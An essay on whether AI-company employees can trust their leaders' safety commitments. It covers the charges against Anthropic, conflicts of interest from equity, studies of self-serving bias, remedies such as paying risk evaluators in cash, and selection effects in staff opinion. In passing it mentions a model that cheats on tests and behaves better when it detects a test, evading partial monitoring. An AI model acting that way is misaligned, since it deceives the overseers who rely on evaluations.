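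These charges aren't equally well supported. Anyone can compare the versions of the safety framework. The severance charge is also documented, because Nanda published the clause he had signed, which clearly required both sides to keep the "terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. He also reported that Anthropic had paid for an independent lawyer to advise him and released him from the clause when he asked, and he remained broadly a fan of the company.

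The charge about the frontier depends on what people remember of private conversations. Some employees have said that holding back was a general aim for a while and never an explicit commitment. Samin also relied on unnamed sources for several new allegations, so readers can't check them. Samin withdrew one quotation after learning that it was someone else's recollection of what an employee had said.

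On lobbying, an Anthropic employee replied that the company had tried to turn a strong bill that couldn't pass into a weaker one that could. Amodei argues more generally that laws written too early risked imposing pointless requirements while missing the most important dangers, so Anthropic backed transparency first to inform later laws. This is a reasonable argument, and the state laws Anthropic supported are evidence that it wasn't simply against regulation. But transparency rules are weaker than the mandatory testing Amodei had recommended to the Senate, so the charge that the company retreated still has some merit.

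Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, objected mainly to Samin's method. He agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and that someone should collect them. But he thought the post was written more to lower trust in Anthropic than to find out what was going on there. Samin hadn't said whether "untrustworthy" meant worse than other AI companies, companies in general or an ordinary person. Leaders also sometimes have to change their minds, so a critic needs a way to tell a change of mind from a deception.

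Ngo also found it hard to separate Samin's evidence from his inferences. For example, Samin wrote that Anthropic was now basically as focused on commercial products as OpenAI. Ngo pointed out that the two companies might divide their staff, computing power and executives' time very differently, and he couldn't tell whether Samin knew anything about this. He would have preferred a few well-supported claims that Anthropic had broken a clear standard.

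Samin replied that a system can have many parts and still be untrustworthy as a whole. Another commenter thought Ngo's focus on motives missed the point. They argued that Anthropic had made explicit statements and then acted against them, so readers needed to know whether it would keep other commitments when it had incentives not to. This seems right, but Ngo's standard is more useful to an employee. Ruth can do more with the finding that her company has twice dropped a promise about testing without telling anyone than with the conclusion that it is untrustworthy.

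An employee on Anthropic's alignment team defended the company by saying that he had a lot of non-public information that pointed to very different conclusions from Samin's evidence. Someone replied that such comments often contain nothing an outsider can evaluate, and so amount to asking readers to defer. Employees who accept their leaders' private explanations are deferring in much the same way, so readers who trust those employees are indirectly trusting the leaders.

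### Faithful leaders, drifted leaders and ordinary bias

One commenter, Lucie, offered a simpler version of the problem, though Samin rejected it as a summary of his own view. Lucie thought Anthropic's leaders had probably given staff a convincing explanation for each incident, which would fit two hypotheses. The leaders might still be pursuing the company's mission and giving true explanations, or they might have drifted from the mission and be using their persuasiveness and control over information to convince employees that every decision served it. Lucie advised employees to keep both possibilities in mind and to plan what they would do in the worse case.

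If both hypotheses predict satisfied employees, then satisfaction is weak evidence for either. Suppose that Ruth is 80% confident that her leaders are faithful, which is odds of 4 to 1. She thinks that faithful leaders would give her a satisfying explanation of a worrying decision 95% of the time. Persuasive leaders who had drifted would manage it 85% of the time, because they choose which facts she hears. After hearing a satisfying explanation, her odds should be

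4 × (0.95 / 0.85) ≈ 4.5,

which is a confidence of about 82%. The meeting may have left her feeling much more reassured than that.

An unsatisfying explanation would change Ruth's confidence more. Her odds would become 4 × (0.05 / 0.15), or about 1.3 to 1, and her confidence would fall to 57%. Leaders who control the information should rarely fail to explain themselves well, so such a failure is worth noticing. A satisfying explanation would also be stronger evidence if Ruth could check the facts in it. If drifted leaders could then satisfy her only 30% of the time, a satisfying explanation would raise her confidence to about 93%.

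A reply to Lucie argued that both hypotheses left out the most likely case, which was that Anthropic's leaders meant well and still did some things that were bad for the mission. It described coordinated deceit by the leaders as "extremely implausible", partly because the company employs many people who had quit OpenAI in protest over that kind of conduct. The leaders might instead have biased beliefs about what would help, or report events selectively in ways that don't feel like deception to them. Employees who cared less about the mission might act without enough supervision, and a large organisation might drop tasks without any one person being at fault. Samin agreed that this was closer to his view.

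The reply is persuasive about deceit, since a plan to betray the mission would be hard to keep secret among people who had already left one company over such things. But it doesn't make deference safer, because leaders who sincerely believe a biased account will explain it as convincingly as leaders who are right, and an employee who is good at spotting liars will find nothing wrong. The leaders' large stakes in the company could cause this bias without anyone intending it.

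What employees should do depends on whether the company's failures come from deception by its leaders or from bias and dropped tasks. If leaders are deceiving employees, asking better questions might only get more convincing lies. If the trouble is bias and dropped tasks, an employee who asks why nobody ran a promised test may get someone to run it. The reply suggests asking which people can be relied on to carry out a project with its safety aims intact, what biases persist in a particular part of the company, and whether the failures are bad enough to make one's own work there harmful on balance. Employees can make some progress on these questions without first deciding whether the chief executive is a good person.

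### Decisions that leaders cannot explain

Leaders can reply that some decisions have good reasons they can't make public. Explaining a decision might reveal a security weakness, break a promise to a government or show a rival what the company plans next. Ngo thought that people outside the labs badly underestimate how many things lab leaders are handling at once, and how easily a broadly trustworthy person could get a few of them wrong. Requiring leaders to justify every decision in public would probably make them worse at their jobs.

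One critic of Anthropic thought many of its staff trusted the leaders too much, but still made a fairly good case for leaving strategy to them. Most safety-minded employees are busy with their own jobs, and it would take them a long time to learn enough about, say, state legislation to push back usefully. The critic also thought the leaders had sometimes been right when safety-minded people were wrong. The main example was Anthropic's decision to push the frontier after all. The critic considered this probably good for the world, but also thought the leaders had been either dishonest or careless in predicting their own behaviour.

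Secrecy is a good reason not to publish an explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation would be convincing. Leaders can also do several things short of publishing it. Samin asked them to at least say openly when they have a detailed plan they must keep secret. Another critic suggested letting an auditor read the agreement that governs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and publish an impression of it. A more ambitious and untested proposal is for Anthropic to record everything that happens inside the company and bind itself to publish the records ten years later. That would probably be too late to correct a bad decision about superhuman AI, but leaders who expected the records to be published might argue more carefully now.

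### What Ruth can check

Ruth has a job and can't spend her evenings auditing the company. Whether she owes anyone that effort is a separate question, but she can do a few quick checks without access to confidential information.

Ruth can compare what the leaders promised with what they later did. It helps to copy out the exact words, because people tend to remember a promise as stronger or vaguer than it was. For each change, she should note whether the leaders announced it, what reason they gave, and whether it made the company more or less cautious. A company may say openly that it no longer thinks it can keep a promise and explain why. But if it deletes the promise and leaves the deletion out of its list of changes, she has reason to trust its other promises less, even if the new policy is better.

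The direction of the changes matters too. Samin argued that leaders who were just learning would change their minds in various directions, while Anthropic's had consistently moved towards less caution. If each change were independent and equally likely to go either way, all six would go towards less caution less than 2% of the time. But the changes may not be independent, since one discovery, such as a rival catching up, could justify all six. A critic may also have picked the six from a longer list. A fair list for Anthropic would include its support for SB 53 and the stronger protections it applied to Claude Opus 4, as its framework required. Ruth would need a full list for her own company before counting.

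She can also write down predictions. One commenter on Anthropic's early strategy observed that a strategy is a kind of prediction, because it should rule out some things a company might do next. Ruth's leaders say that they would delay a launch if a serious safety test failed. In January she writes down that, after such a failure, faithful leaders would delay 70% of the time, allowing for false alarms, and drifted ones 20% of the time. If a test fails in June and the company delays, her confidence that the leaders are faithful should rise from 80% to about 93%. If the company launches on schedule, her confidence should fall to 60%. She will have decided in advance how much the launch should count against the leaders, even if they explain it very well.

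Some employees already do something like this. The Anthropic alignment researcher who defended the company said he kept written red lines that would cause him to quit. Such lines work best when they describe something the employee would see. "The company releases a model without the evaluation it promised" is a much more usable red line than "I lose trust in the leaders," because the explanations that reassure an employee about each decision will also keep her from noticing that she has crossed the second line.

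Finally, she can ask an informed outsider. The critic who doubted that employees could usefully second-guess their leaders suggested that employees might delegate the judgement to someone with less of a conflict of interest, who could do the research once for many people. Ruth could choose someone who follows AI legislation and ask what they think of her company's position on a bill. She would need to share only public facts, so she would break no confidence. She should ask before repeating the leaders' explanation, or she will mostly learn whether it persuades other people too. It would also help to describe the decision without saying which company made it, and to ask herself whether she would accept the same explanation from the rival.

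Outsiders have their own biases. People who publicly attack AI companies may be unusually suspicious or fond of conflict, and those who want to stay on good terms with the companies may be too polite. Ruth's best choice is probably an outsider who has sometimes defended her company and sometimes criticised it. Even that person can't tell her whether the rival is more reckless. But if the outsider has studied the same public evidence and finds the leaders' claim about the rival weak, Ruth should ask the leaders what else they know. If they say they can't tell her, she can keep working there, but she shouldn't tell her friend that the company has good reasons for racing.

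## How money, careers and loyalty affect judgement

Ruth's leaders have fortunes tied up in the company, and Ruth has a smaller amount. They all have a conflict of interest, meaning a personal stake that could distort a judgement they should make on other grounds. A person can have a conflict of interest without being biased, dishonest or wrong.

Suppose Daniel, an engineer at Ruth's company, tells the board that the company doesn't need to pause training. He has a conflict of interest if he owns shares that a pause would make less valuable, whatever he thinks of the pause. He is biased if the shares affected his conclusion, for instance because he looked harder for mistakes in the alarming test results than in the reassuring ones. He is dishonest if he privately thinks the company should pause. He is mistaken if the company should pause, even if he owns no shares and reasoned carefully,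 and if he is biased he may still be right by luck.

This kind of bias usually comes from motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants. People usually don't notice they are doing it, so Daniel can't rule it out by asking himself whether he is being honest. Other people can't see his bias either, but they can find out about his shares, so impartiality rules tend to target conflicts of interest rather than bias itself.

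### Five million dollars and a pause

Daniel holds $5 million in shares and expects a pause to cut the price by 40%. A pause would therefore cost him $2 million.

Suppose Daniel would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance of dying, and the pause would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 percentage point. The lower risk is then worth $100,000 to him, but the pause would cost him $2 million. Across eight billion people, the same reduction in risk would prevent 80 million expected deaths. A pause could therefore be bad for Daniel's own interests and still be extremely good for humanity.

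Daniel would probably give up $2 million to save 80 million lives if he were sure of the numbers. But he isn't sure, so what he wants to be true can influence his judgement. In the earlier racing example, speeding up was worth doing only if it added less than 2 points of danger. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence gives an estimate of 2.2. If Daniel's stake leads him to lower that by a fifth, to about 1.8, he recommends racing, and a reader of his analysis would probably not notice the bias. If the fair estimate were 6, the same bias wouldn't change his recommendation, so conflicts of interest matter most when a question is close.

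The incentive to lie also depends on how much influence an employee has. If Daniel's opinion changes the chance of a pause by 0.1 percentage points, lying would protect only $2,000 of his wealth in expectation. An executive with $1 billion in shares who could change the chance by 30 points would protect $120 million. Daniel has little reason to lie, but he may still fool himself, because it is pleasant to believe that his savings are safe and that he earned them honourably.

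Owning shares gives employees some reason to be careful, since a scandal would lower the share price. It gives much less protection against the worst outcomes, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however many other people are harmed.

### Anthropic's flotation

When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, its employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million per person (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). Early employees' large holdings pull this average up. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees, about half the staff, had more than $10 million, which suggests that a typical holding is closer to $10 million than to $44 million. Daniel, with $5 million, would be in the poorer half of the staff.

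Most of these gains came from growth in the company's value. Employees held about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price, in this case $2.91 on average. At $83 a share, the average option was worth about $80.

The flotation also gave employees a share price to watch every day. The shares closed their first day at $97.17 and were down to $87.64 two trading days later (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Someone with 100,000 shares lost about $950,000 on paper over those two days. Employees can now see within minutes how bad news affects their wealth, including bad news that came from their own team.

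Employees can do little to reduce this conflict of interest in the first few months after the flotation. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company announces its 2026 earnings. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). After that, employees should find it easier to reduce the conflict, because anyone who wants to sell will have a buyer. But some may not want to sell, as many kept their shares when they had the chance in spring 2026, hoping for a higher price, according to SightsIn Plus.

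### Careers, friends and the mission

An employee with no shares still has reasons to think well of the company. Her manager decides whether to promote her, and a researcher whose tests keep delaying launches may worry about becoming known as difficult. She may also want a job at another AI company one day. If she is used to a salary of several hundred thousand dollars and has a large mortgage, she can lose a lot by making trouble.

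Friendship may affect judgement more than money does. Ruth eats lunch with the people who trained the model that cheats. If she called the company reckless, she would be criticising them, and they are also the people she would normally ask whether her worries are reasonable. In a 2025 online discussion about equity, one Anthropic employee readily admitted to many biases, including those from his social environment, a stable, high-status job, fear of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know. He was confident that the value of his shares contributed only a "tiny tiny fraction" of the pressure on his thinking.

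He may be right about the proportions, but his evidence was partly that he didn't notice the money influencing him when he argued for things that would cost the company. Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions. He accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it.

Professional identity is another source of bias. Someone who has spent ten years making models more capable will find it painful to conclude that the work was a mistake. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, has described his own motivated reasoning. Professional identity can also push people towards alarm. A safety researcher's work matters more if the danger is great, and she would lose some of her standing if ordinary engineering turned out to be enough to make AI safe.

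Belief in the mission is probably the hardest of these influences to notice, because it doesn't feel like self-interest. Ruth took her job to help prevent a disaster. If the company is making one more likely, she has spent three years adding to the danger. That gives her a strong motive to believe the leaders' story about the reckless rival, and she would still have that motive if she gave up all her shares.

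### Experiments on self-serving judgement

Experiments with an invented lawsuit provide some good evidence that a stake can change what people sincerely believe. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a motorcycle accident for which the plaintiff was suing the defendant for $100,000. Both students in each pair read the same 27 pages of testimony and background, and knew that a judge had read them too and decided on an award.

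Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award, with a reward for accuracy. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The results counted towards the students' grades.

In the ordinary version of the experiment, plaintiffs' guesses of the award were on average $21,783 higher than defendants'. The students had been given their roles at random shortly before, had identical evidence and gained by being accurate, but their guesses still favoured their own side. Across the whole experiment, the pairs who settled had differed by $6,562 on average, while those who failed to settle, which cost them money, had differed by $41,800.

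Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed this research in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. A plaintiff, for example, gives more weight to favourable testimony. They also found biased ideas of fairness in a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, so the effect also occurs outside experiments with students.

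Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the bias. In *Creating Convergence*, 26 pairs negotiated as usual and 23 pairs made such a list first. The gap between the two sides' guesses was smaller in the pairs that made a list, at $4,676, and 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the other pairs. Warning people about the bias didn't help. In earlier work by the same researchers, negotiators who had learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

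The students in this experiment were playing opponents in a lawsuit, which invites people to take sides, while Ruth is supposed to find out the truth. She also knows her evidence much better than they knew theirs. But she has had three years to become attached to her side, has far more at stake than a grade, and will never see a judge's figure that shows how wrong she was about the rival. It would be surprising if the bias disappeared under those conditions, but we can't tell from the experiment how large it would be.

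### Stock options and silence

The lawsuit experiments are about what people believe, but equity may also affect what employees report. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines this at ordinary companies whose shareholders had sued them over false accounts. False accounts usually push up the share price, so employees with options gain while the fraud lasts.

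The sample covered 784 lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016) gives the total as 1,243 company-years of alleged violations, which the researchers compared with other companies in a standard database of executive pay. Posner (2016) reports the main results, with options measured as a percentage of all the company's shares:

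| | Options for ordinary staff |
|---|---|
| Granted by accused companies during the violation | 2.49% |
| Granted by comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Granted by accused companies where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| Granted by accused companies where nobody did | 2.44% |

The accused companies had granted less before the violation began (2.17%) and after it became public (1.67%). The options that employees already held showed the same pattern as the new grants, at 3.47% of shares at companies with a whistleblower and 6.14% at companies without one.

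This fits the theory that managers buy silence with options, but other explanations fit too. A company whose share price is soaring may find options a cheap way to pay people and may also be tempted to fake its results to keep the price up. Its employees may stay quiet because they admire the company. Call and colleagues describe their evidence as circumstantial, since they couldn't observe why anyone spoke or kept silent, and Sloan (2016), in a discussion of their paper, adds that the evidence is puzzling in several respects. The sample also leaves out any company that was never sued because its employees stayed silent.

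*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies manipulated their earnings more when ordinary staff received more stock options. The companies did this by changing real business decisions rather than accounting entries. The link was weaker where monitoring was intense. If the same holds for AI companies, outside checks matter more as staff receive more equity.

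Both studies give some reason to doubt that well-paid employees will reliably speak up just because there are thousands of them. However, neither study is about judging danger. An accountant who hides a fraud knows the truth, while an AI researcher who keeps quiet about a worrying test may have persuaded herself that it means little.

### Carlsmith's reasons for accepting equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He said publicly that he thought the technology had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

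A reader called Adam asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity. Adam had made the general argument a year earlier in *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* (2024). Nearly all AI company staff receive much of their pay in equity, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so almost everyone whose job is to warn that a model is unsafe would lose a great deal of money by doing so. The company could avoid this by paying them in cash.

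Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and distinguished two ways it could do harm. Equity could distort his beliefs, for example about the results of a safety evaluation. It could also give him different interests from everyone else, so that he would see the danger accurately and still prefer the choice that made him richer. He thought refusing equity would "go far" towards solving this, but not all the way, because an employee might also avoid annoying people to protect a cash salary.

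He accepted the equity anyway, for the time being, partly because he could give the money away. He acknowledged that he also wanted security, freedom to choose his next job, the ability to fund his own projects, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. He was also unsure what general rule would be best. If only safety staff had to give up equity, and got nothing in exchange, good researchers might choose to work on capabilities instead. He planned to keep thinking about it, consult friends and colleagues, and sell or give up the equity if his role or the wider situation changed.

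Carlsmith's account is unusually candid, and he had some protection that most employees lack. He had published his views on AI risk in detail before joining, so anyone can check whether they change. He also planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave.

The weak point is his plan to decide later. When he joined, none of his equity had vested, so refusing it would have meant giving up money he had never had. He has more to give up each year he stays, and by the time he decides, the equity may already have affected his judgement. It would be safer to write down in advance what would make him sell, such as gaining a vote on whether to release a model, and to ask someone outside the company to hold him to it.

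Anthropic tries to deal with the problem partly through hiring. In August 2026, Axios' *Scoop* reported that an interviewer had asked one applicant how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script, and other applicants remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question was not originally part of the process, though posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, suggest that interviewers were asking it in 2025.

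One person wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like it. If interviewers mark candidates down for that answer, the question may favour people who hide their feelings about money over people who admit them. Candidates can also rehearse, and Axios notes that some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. The question may be more useful after hiring, because an employee who argues for an expensive delay can remind colleagues that they all said they would accept one.

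### Whether conflicts discredit a view

A conflict of interest doesn't make a belief false. If Daniel gives the board a calculation showing that a pause would achieve nothing, the board should check it, and his shares don't affect whether it is correct. His shares matter when he asks the board to trust his judgement on something it can't check. Most of what insiders say about strategy relies at least partly on judgement that others can't check.

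His shares also affect different statements differently. Suppose the board thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and asks for an opinion either from Daniel or from an evaluator who is paid in cash. The numbers here are invented:

| | Daniel | Cash-paid evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of a warning if the model is safe | 2% | 10% |
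| Board's belief in danger after a warning | 95% | 89% |
| Board's belief in danger after an all-clear | 38% | 18% |

A warning from Daniel is more convincing because it costs him money. One participant in the discussion of *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* called this the strongest objection to the proposal, and added that colleagues may listen more to an evaluator who is one of them and stands to lose as much as they do. But in the example Daniel catches only 40% of dangerous models, while the cash-paid evaluator catches 80%. Making warnings more persuasive doesn't seem worth having half as many. The participant also favoured cash in the end.

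Outsiders have conflicts of interest too. A rival's chief executive would gain if Anthropic paused. A third-party evaluator may want to be invited back, and a writer whose readers pay for alarming news has a financial incentive to be alarmed. Former employees often keep their shares, as Ngo did. Charities expecting donations from Anthropic's staff, including some that work on AI safety, now have an interest in its share price. Carlsmith owned shares in other AI-related companies before he joined Anthropic.

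Not everyone is equally compromised. A charity worker hoping for a grant stands to gain or lose less than an engineer with $10 million at stake. Outsiders also have more varied interests than a company's shareholders, whose interests mostly align. If a rival, a critic and an employee with a large holding all agree that a test was badly run, their conflicts can't easily explain the agreement. Some outsiders also take steps to reduce their conflicts. According to Pollard, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund AI safety work, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally.

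### Remedies

**Cash pay** removes the link between an evaluator's wealth and the share price. One objection is the expense. A participant in the 2024 discussion put mid-level pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, paying a thousand employees entirely in cash would take about $600 million more a year. But few employees evaluate risk, and paying 50 of them this way would take about $28 million more a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the flotation at $131 billion.

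The harder problem is that evaluators paid in cash instead of equity would miss out on the gains. Someone who had made that choice in Anthropic's early years would now be working with colleagues who have $100 million. The company would also have to define who counts as an evaluator, and moving in and out of the job would be harder. Despite these problems, a company that thinks its models could kill people can probably afford to pay 50 evaluators very well.

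**Divestment**, or selling the shares, works for people who already have them. If the rules for Anthropic's staff applied to all of Daniel's $5 million, he could sell 10% on the first day and 35% after the earnings announcement. If the share price stayed the same, he would have $2.75 million left, and a 40% fall would then cost him $1.1 million instead of $2 million. Shares that haven't vested would still tie him to the company.

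A safety researcher who sells company shares just before a bad test result becomes public may be trading illegally on inside information. Selling on a schedule fixed in advance avoids this. Anthropic has considered requiring all its employees to sell on such schedules, according to a report by The Information relayed in AskFuzz's *Anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post IPO*. Anthropic isn't known to have made a final decision.

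About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its **donation programme**, Canelakes reports, and the company adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees, or one for newer employees. Pledging reduces the personal conflict of interest but may create another. Suppose Daniel pledges half his $5 million in shares and gets the three-for-one match. A 40% fall in the share price now costs him only $1 million, but it costs his chosen charities $4 million. If he cares about them, he has more at stake in the share price than before, and a more altruistic reason to want it to rise.

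It also matters whether a pledge is binding. At least one employee says he has made a legally binding pledge of half his equity. The founders have promised to give away 80% of theirs, but the company's filing describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Disclosure takes little effort and lets listeners adjust. Ngo's argument about Anthropic was easier to weigh because he had said how much of his wealth was in OpenAI. But disclosure leaves the stake in place, and the lawsuit experiments suggest that knowing about a bias does little to reduce it. A company could make disclosure more useful by also requiring anyone who signs a safety assessment to write down the best case against their own conclusion, much as the students in those experiments listed the weaknesses in their own side's case. This would take only an afternoon, though nobody has shown that it works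 on questions about AI.

**Stepping aside** from particular decisions lets a company use what employees know without letting their stakes decide the result. Ruth could present her cheating tests to the people deciding on a release and then leave the room. It is difficult to find qualified people without such stakes to make the decision. If every qualified employee owns shares, the company needs some staff paid in cash instead of shares, or outsiders with real authority.

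Anthropic applies this principle to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company. But Mowshowitz believes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trustees. If he is right, the people with the most to lose from a pause could block one.

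## What staff opinion tells an outsider

Averaging the opinions of many employees cancels some individual mistakes, and in the Glassdoor research larger and more varied groups of staff made better predictions. But averaging can't cancel a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as one caused by the bias of owning company stock. The average also depends on who joined the company, who has left and who is willing to answer.

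### How a company can act against its employees' wishes

In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Vojta Kovarik (2025) begins by observing that a company is worth nothing to its owners if it goes bankrupt or if the world ends. A company that cared only about its finances would therefore regard the end of the world as no worse than bankruptcy.

Kovarik imagines such a company choosing between two options. The first has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. Under the second, the company is certain to lose 20% of its market share. If the company's value is proportional to its market share, it loses 10% of its value on average under the first option and 20% under the second, so it chooses the first. Nearly all its employees might prefer the second, but Kovarik describes several ways the company could still go ahead with the first.

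Hiring can make staff opinion misleading. Nobody can measure the chance of destroying the world, so candidates' estimates will vary. If the true figure is 10% but the company mostly hires people who think it is 1%, its staff will sincerely believe that the dangerous option is fine. This can happen even if recruiters never ask about the risk, because they may prefer candidates who seem excited about the product. A company could also end up with people who see the danger but are too shy to object.

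Another is divided information. An employee might need to know three facts to recognise the danger, each known to a different team that could find it tolerable on its own. One team knows that the model behaves better when it detects a test, another knows that the monitoring system misses a tenth of what the model does, and a third knows that the launch date can't move.

Even employees who agree about the danger have trouble acting together. Suppose all of them oppose a launch, but anyone who refuses to work on it will lose their job to someone more compliant. Each can reasonably conclude that refusing would end their career and change nothing, even though the company couldn't launch if 200 of them refused on the same day. Kovarik advises people to refuse anyway, because finding a replacement takes time and the replacement will probably be less skilled.

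Kovarik expects most of this to happen without anyone intending it, because companies compete and the ones that survive tend to have habits that make money. Someone can therefore consider a company completely untrustworthy and still think everyone who works there is decent. This should worry anyone who has met a few thoughtful researchers from an AI company and concluded that the company can be trusted.

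Kovarik offers the list to show that such a company could exist, not to describe a real one, and accepts that the forces inside AI companies might on balance favour responsible behaviour. The theory is also hard to test, because if an investigator finds no sign of biased hiring, a critic can always reply that the bias works less directly. Kovarik acknowledges this problem and doesn't claim to have solved it.

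### Replies from inside the industry

An OpenAI employee who posts under the name leogao replied with guesses about how well the list fits OpenAI. Leogao called selective hiring "very real", saying that many people who worry that AI could wipe out humanity refuse to join the company, and many who join and care a lot become stressed and leave. Leogao thought secrecy between teams mattered less, partly because teams in a big company fail to talk to each other anyway. Leogao knew of only one person who had arguably lost a job at OpenAI for acting on such worries, in complicated circumstances. (OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers a year later.) Leogao thought most of the worried people who left did so because they felt sidelined.

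Leogao also described how the company gives promotions and resources to people whose work is obviously useful to it. A safety project therefore does much better if it also makes models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. Over time, researchers choose such projects without anyone having to forbid the others.

Leogao's most surprising guess was that the vast majority of people at OpenAI don't consider extinction from AI a serious possibility. Another participant called this insane, since the heads of the companies keep saying in public that it could happen. Leogao thought it was normal, because for most people a job is just a job. They care about their families and houses, and about whether they enjoy the work and like their colleagues. The average Amazon employee, similarly, probably has no strong opinion about delivery drones. OpenAI had also roughly doubled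 in size every year leogao had been there, which makes it very hard to keep everyone thinking alike.

Kovarik describes staff who want to stop but can't. If leogao is right, many other employees have no such wish, but their silence doesn't mean they approve of the strategy. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees think its strategy is reckless, 200 think it is wise and 700 have never thought much about it. The company could truthfully announce that 90% of its staff have no objection, and an outsider would learn almost nothing about whether the strategy is wise.

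Another participant suggested that many employees accept a dangerous strategy because they think their own company would use its power better than whoever replaced it, for example by lobbying for good laws or showing that some cheap safety measure works. This may be a sensible reason at a particular company, but the participant worried that so many people at so many companies believe it. If the staff of five companies each believe that theirs is the best one to lead, at least four of the five are wrong. The more modest belief that one's company is better than its likely replacement could be true at several companies, but not at the worst one, where the staff may feel just as confident. Employees usually can't tell whether the belief is true of their own company, because they see so little of their rivals' safety work.

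### Who joins and who leaves

A selection effect is a distortion in a group's opinion caused by who joins, who leaves and who speaks. It can greatly change staff opinion at a company even if no employee changes their mind.

Suppose that a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 400 think its strategy is reckless. Each year 25% of these critics leave, but only 5% of the others do. The company replaces everyone who leaves, and 20% of the replacements are critics. In the first year 100 critics and 30 others leave, and 26 of the 130 replacements are critics, so the number of critics falls to 326. The same rates then give:

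| | Critics | Others | Critics' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| After one year | 326 | 674 | 33% |
| After two years | 268 | 732 | 27% |
| After three years | 221 | 779 | 22% |

The company could truthfully report that the share of staff who don't think the strategy is reckless had risen from 60% to 78% in three years. That would sound as if the leaders had persuaded their critics. If the rates never changed, critics would eventually level off at just under 5% of the staff, even though one in five recruits was a critic.

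Departures reduce the share of critics more than hiring does. Even if 40% of the replacements were critics, the same share as in the original staff, critics would fall to 28% of staff after three years. A company that hires without bias can still lose most of its critics if they find it an unpleasant place to work.

Former employees give the opposite impression. About 349 people leave over the three years, and 248 of them (71%) are critics. A reporter who mostly interviews former employees would hear from about seven in ten that the company is reckless, while one who visits the office would hear it from about two in ten. Of everyone who worked there during those years, about 35% hold that view.

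Growth can have a similar effect even if nobody leaves. Suppose the original company doubled in a year, as leogao says OpenAI roughly did, and 20% of the 1,000 recruits were critics. The critics' share would fall from 40% to 30%.

Hiring can also select for alarm. Anthropic has screened recruits for concern about AI's risks, which helps explain why many of its staff are concerned. *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) goes much further and treats the belief in extinction as a product of the culture inside the AI companies. That explains how a false belief could spread among clever people, but a true one could spread in the same way, so it doesn't settle whether this belief is false. It does give outsiders a reason not to treat each worried employee's opinion as an independent judgement.

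These effects would distort any staff survey, and so would differences in who replies. Suppose that, in the invented company after three years, only 30% of the critics answer a survey because they doubt that it is anonymous, while 60% of the other staff answer. Critics would then give only 12% of the answers.

A more useful survey would follow the same people from year to year and include those who had left. One participant in the discussion of Kovarik's argument suggested two good questions. How often have employees kept quiet when they disagreed with the company's direction on something important? Of those who spoke up, how many are still on the same team two years later, and how many are still at the company? The company could answer the second question from its own staff records, and publishing the answer would reveal nothing useful to competitors.

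### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff took the same side in a dispute over the company's leadership. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days employees had written a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, and Altman was back within days.

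The agreement of more than 90% of the staff is weaker evidence that the board was wrong than it looks, because the signatories knew little about the board's reasons. In the letter itself, they complained that the board had not given specifics. They could judge what Altman was like to work for and whether the company would survive without him, but not whether he had misled the directors, because most signatories had never seen what he told the board.

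They also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Employees who didn't care about the money still had to decide whether to leave their names off a list that most of their colleagues had signed. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research on "information cascades", in which people stop relying on their own judgement and copy others once enough of them have visibly taken a side. If something like this happened at OpenAI, the last 200 signatures added much less evidence than the first 200.

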